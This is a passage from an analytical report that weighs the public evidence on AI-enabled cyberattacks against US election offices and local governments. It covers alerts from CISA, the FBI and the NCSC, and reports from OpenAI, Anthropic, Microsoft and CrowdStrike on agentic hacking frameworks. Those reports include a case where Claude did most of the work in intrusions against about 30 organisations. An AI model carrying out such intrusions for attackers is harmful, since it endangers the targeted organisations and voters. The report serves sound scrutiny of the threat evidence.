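No public warning from the NCSC, CISA or the FBI about these frameworks identifies an election office as a victim. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that the FBI did not specify which government bodies the attackers had targeted. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) comes closest, stating that the agency had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. The alert does not separate attempts from successful break-ins, and a CISA spokesperson declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies had suffered breaches.

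Even so, some of the local governments probably run elections. The United States has roughly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, and about 8,000 of them, or one in five, run elections. If attackers had hit ten of these governments at random, there would be a 90% chance that at least one ran elections, and if they had hit four, the chance would be 60%. However, attackers do not choose at random, and an intrusion into a town's payroll system may not affect the clerk who runs its elections.

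The campaigns also overlapped with the midterms. On election day, a state election office reported failed attempts to hack its online services, but nothing in the public account connects them with ARTEX or any similar tool.

By then the federal government had become less likely to hear about such attacks. In October, DiMolfetta cited sources who described weakening cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners. Mannix (2026) reported that election officials feared the Trump administration had compromised CISA. A clerk who distrusts the agency has less reason to report an intrusion to it. CISA's assessments could therefore miss attacks on election offices even if they accurately describe attacks on other targets.

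### What AI companies have reported

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can link a suspicious request to the same account's earlier activity, but they often can't see whether the resulting email fooled anyone, and they can't see how people use privately run open-weight models. Microsoft and Google also provide email and cloud services, so they can see some attacks reach their targets.

The companies' earlier reports described modest gains for attackers. In October 2024 OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 20 operations that year, some of which produced material about elections. It said it had seen no meaningful breakthrough in attackers' ability to create new malware or build viral audiences. In January 2025 Google said that government-backed hackers were using its Gemini model for research, coding and translation, and that this had made them more productive without giving them new capabilities.

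In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated news stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Ahmed wrote that the operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their articles, and that legitimate outlets published some of them. A government could easily have paid people to write 100 articles, so AI probably saved time and translation work more than it made the operation possible. The same method could get a false story about a county's ballots into a legitimate outlet, but Ahmed does not mention election offices.

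Reports on intrusions have changed more. In November 2025 Anthropic described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The company estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions. If those percentages also applied to working hours, each attack would have needed a tenth to a fifth of the usual human labour. The group succeeded in only a few cases, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

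Anthropic later analysed 832 AI-enabled cases from March 2025 to March 2026, according to Inc.'s *AI Is Changing How Cyber Attacks Happen* (2026). In 67% of them, attackers had used AI to prepare their attacks, for example by writing malware. The company also said attackers were using AI in later and more complex stages, where it can save more than it does on phishing emails. But every case involved AI, so the 67% figure doesn't measure how common AI is in attacks generally.

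In October 2026 Microsoft said that a group aligned with the Chinese state had used ARTEX in an attack through ConnectWise, a company whose software lets IT contractors manage their clients' computers. The group's AI agents tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations, The Hacker News reported, and in several cases gained privileged access within three hours of first targeting an organisation. Such an attack could reach a small election office that the attackers had not chosen, if its IT contractor used the compromised software. The Hacker News did not mention any such case in its summary of Microsoft's findings.

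Real campaigns also provide a rough success rate, which the laboratory tests could not. The security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to another Chinese group, which targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine of them, a success rate of at most 4.5%. If every attempt had cost $168, the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run in the British tests, each success would have cost at least $3,700. The true figure could be much lower, because many attempts probably failed early and cheaply. CrowdStrike's figures do not include a comparison with people doing the same work by hand.

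Amazon reported a possible exception to the official view that these tools exploit only familiar weaknesses. It said that Chinese hackers breaching universities in Asia had used Cairn, another framework, and had allegedly discovered a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker did not know about. Skilled people found such flaws long before generative AI, so AI would still only have sped up work that people could already do. But installing every available update would not have protected an office against this flaw.

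The clearest company report of an attack on a local government before an election does not involve AI. In August 2024 Microsoft said that Iranian hackers had got into a county employee's account in a swing state by trying common passwords on many accounts, a method that simple software automated years ago. Microsoft saw no access beyond that account, and it was unclear whether the hackers were interested in the election.

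All these companies have an interest in what their reports conclude. An AI company's safeguards look effective when it reports catching criminals, and a report that attackers gained little helps it argue against stricter rules. A dramatic account of automated hacking can also advertise a model's capabilities. Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike sell security products, so they benefit when customers are worried. A company's admission that attackers used its own model successfully is more believable than its general claims about the threat, because the admission may damage its reputation.

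### Forecasts, observations and repetition

The table sorts the main statements by what they can show about attacks on election offices.

| Statement | Kind | Published evidence | Names a local election office as a victim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, January 2024: AI will increase attacks | Forecast | No count | No |
| US intelligence, September 2024: AI has sped up influence operations | Observation | General description | No |
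| NCSC, May 2025: fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 | Forecast | No count | No |
| Microsoft, October 2026: AI agents tried over 2,250 cloud systems | Observation | Count from one campaign | No |
| NCSC, November 2026: marked rise since September | Observation | No count | No |
| CISA, December 2026: numerous incidents, some in local government | Observation | No count | No |
| FBI, December 2026: AI-enabled campaigns since October | Observation | Technical traces, no count | No |

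The late-2026 observations are not fully independent. CISA's alert refers readers to texts by the FBI, the NCSC, Google, Microsoft and Canada's cybersecurity agency, which also contributed to the alert. The Canadian agency described incidents in which attackers took less than three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems. Microsoft had already reported the same time for the same step, so the two may be describing the same attacks. Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts at about the same time as CISA, according to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026).

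Some of the agencies' agreement comes from separate evidence, because CISA responded to incidents itself and organisations in Britain reported theirs to the NCSC. The agreement is good evidence that AI-assisted intrusions increased in autumn 2026. It is much weaker evidence about whether the attacks were new, because agencies that read each other's drafts and alerts are likely to describe attacks in the same way.

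For the Brennan Center's review of foreign election interference, *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, Tisler (2026) also relied on other organisations' evidence, using threat reports from technology companies and independent monitors to get "a glimpse" of foreign adversaries' changing tactics. Citing both the review and OpenAI's report on the same operation would count one piece of evidence twice.

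Repetition can also make a small study look like a large one. Microsoft's 2025 *Digital Defense Report* said that 54% of people clicked on AI-automated phishing emails, compared with 12% for ordinary ones, and that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. These figures match the results of Heiding and colleagues' 2024 trial, which had about 25 volunteers in each group, though a reader might assume they came from the billions of emails Microsoft scans.
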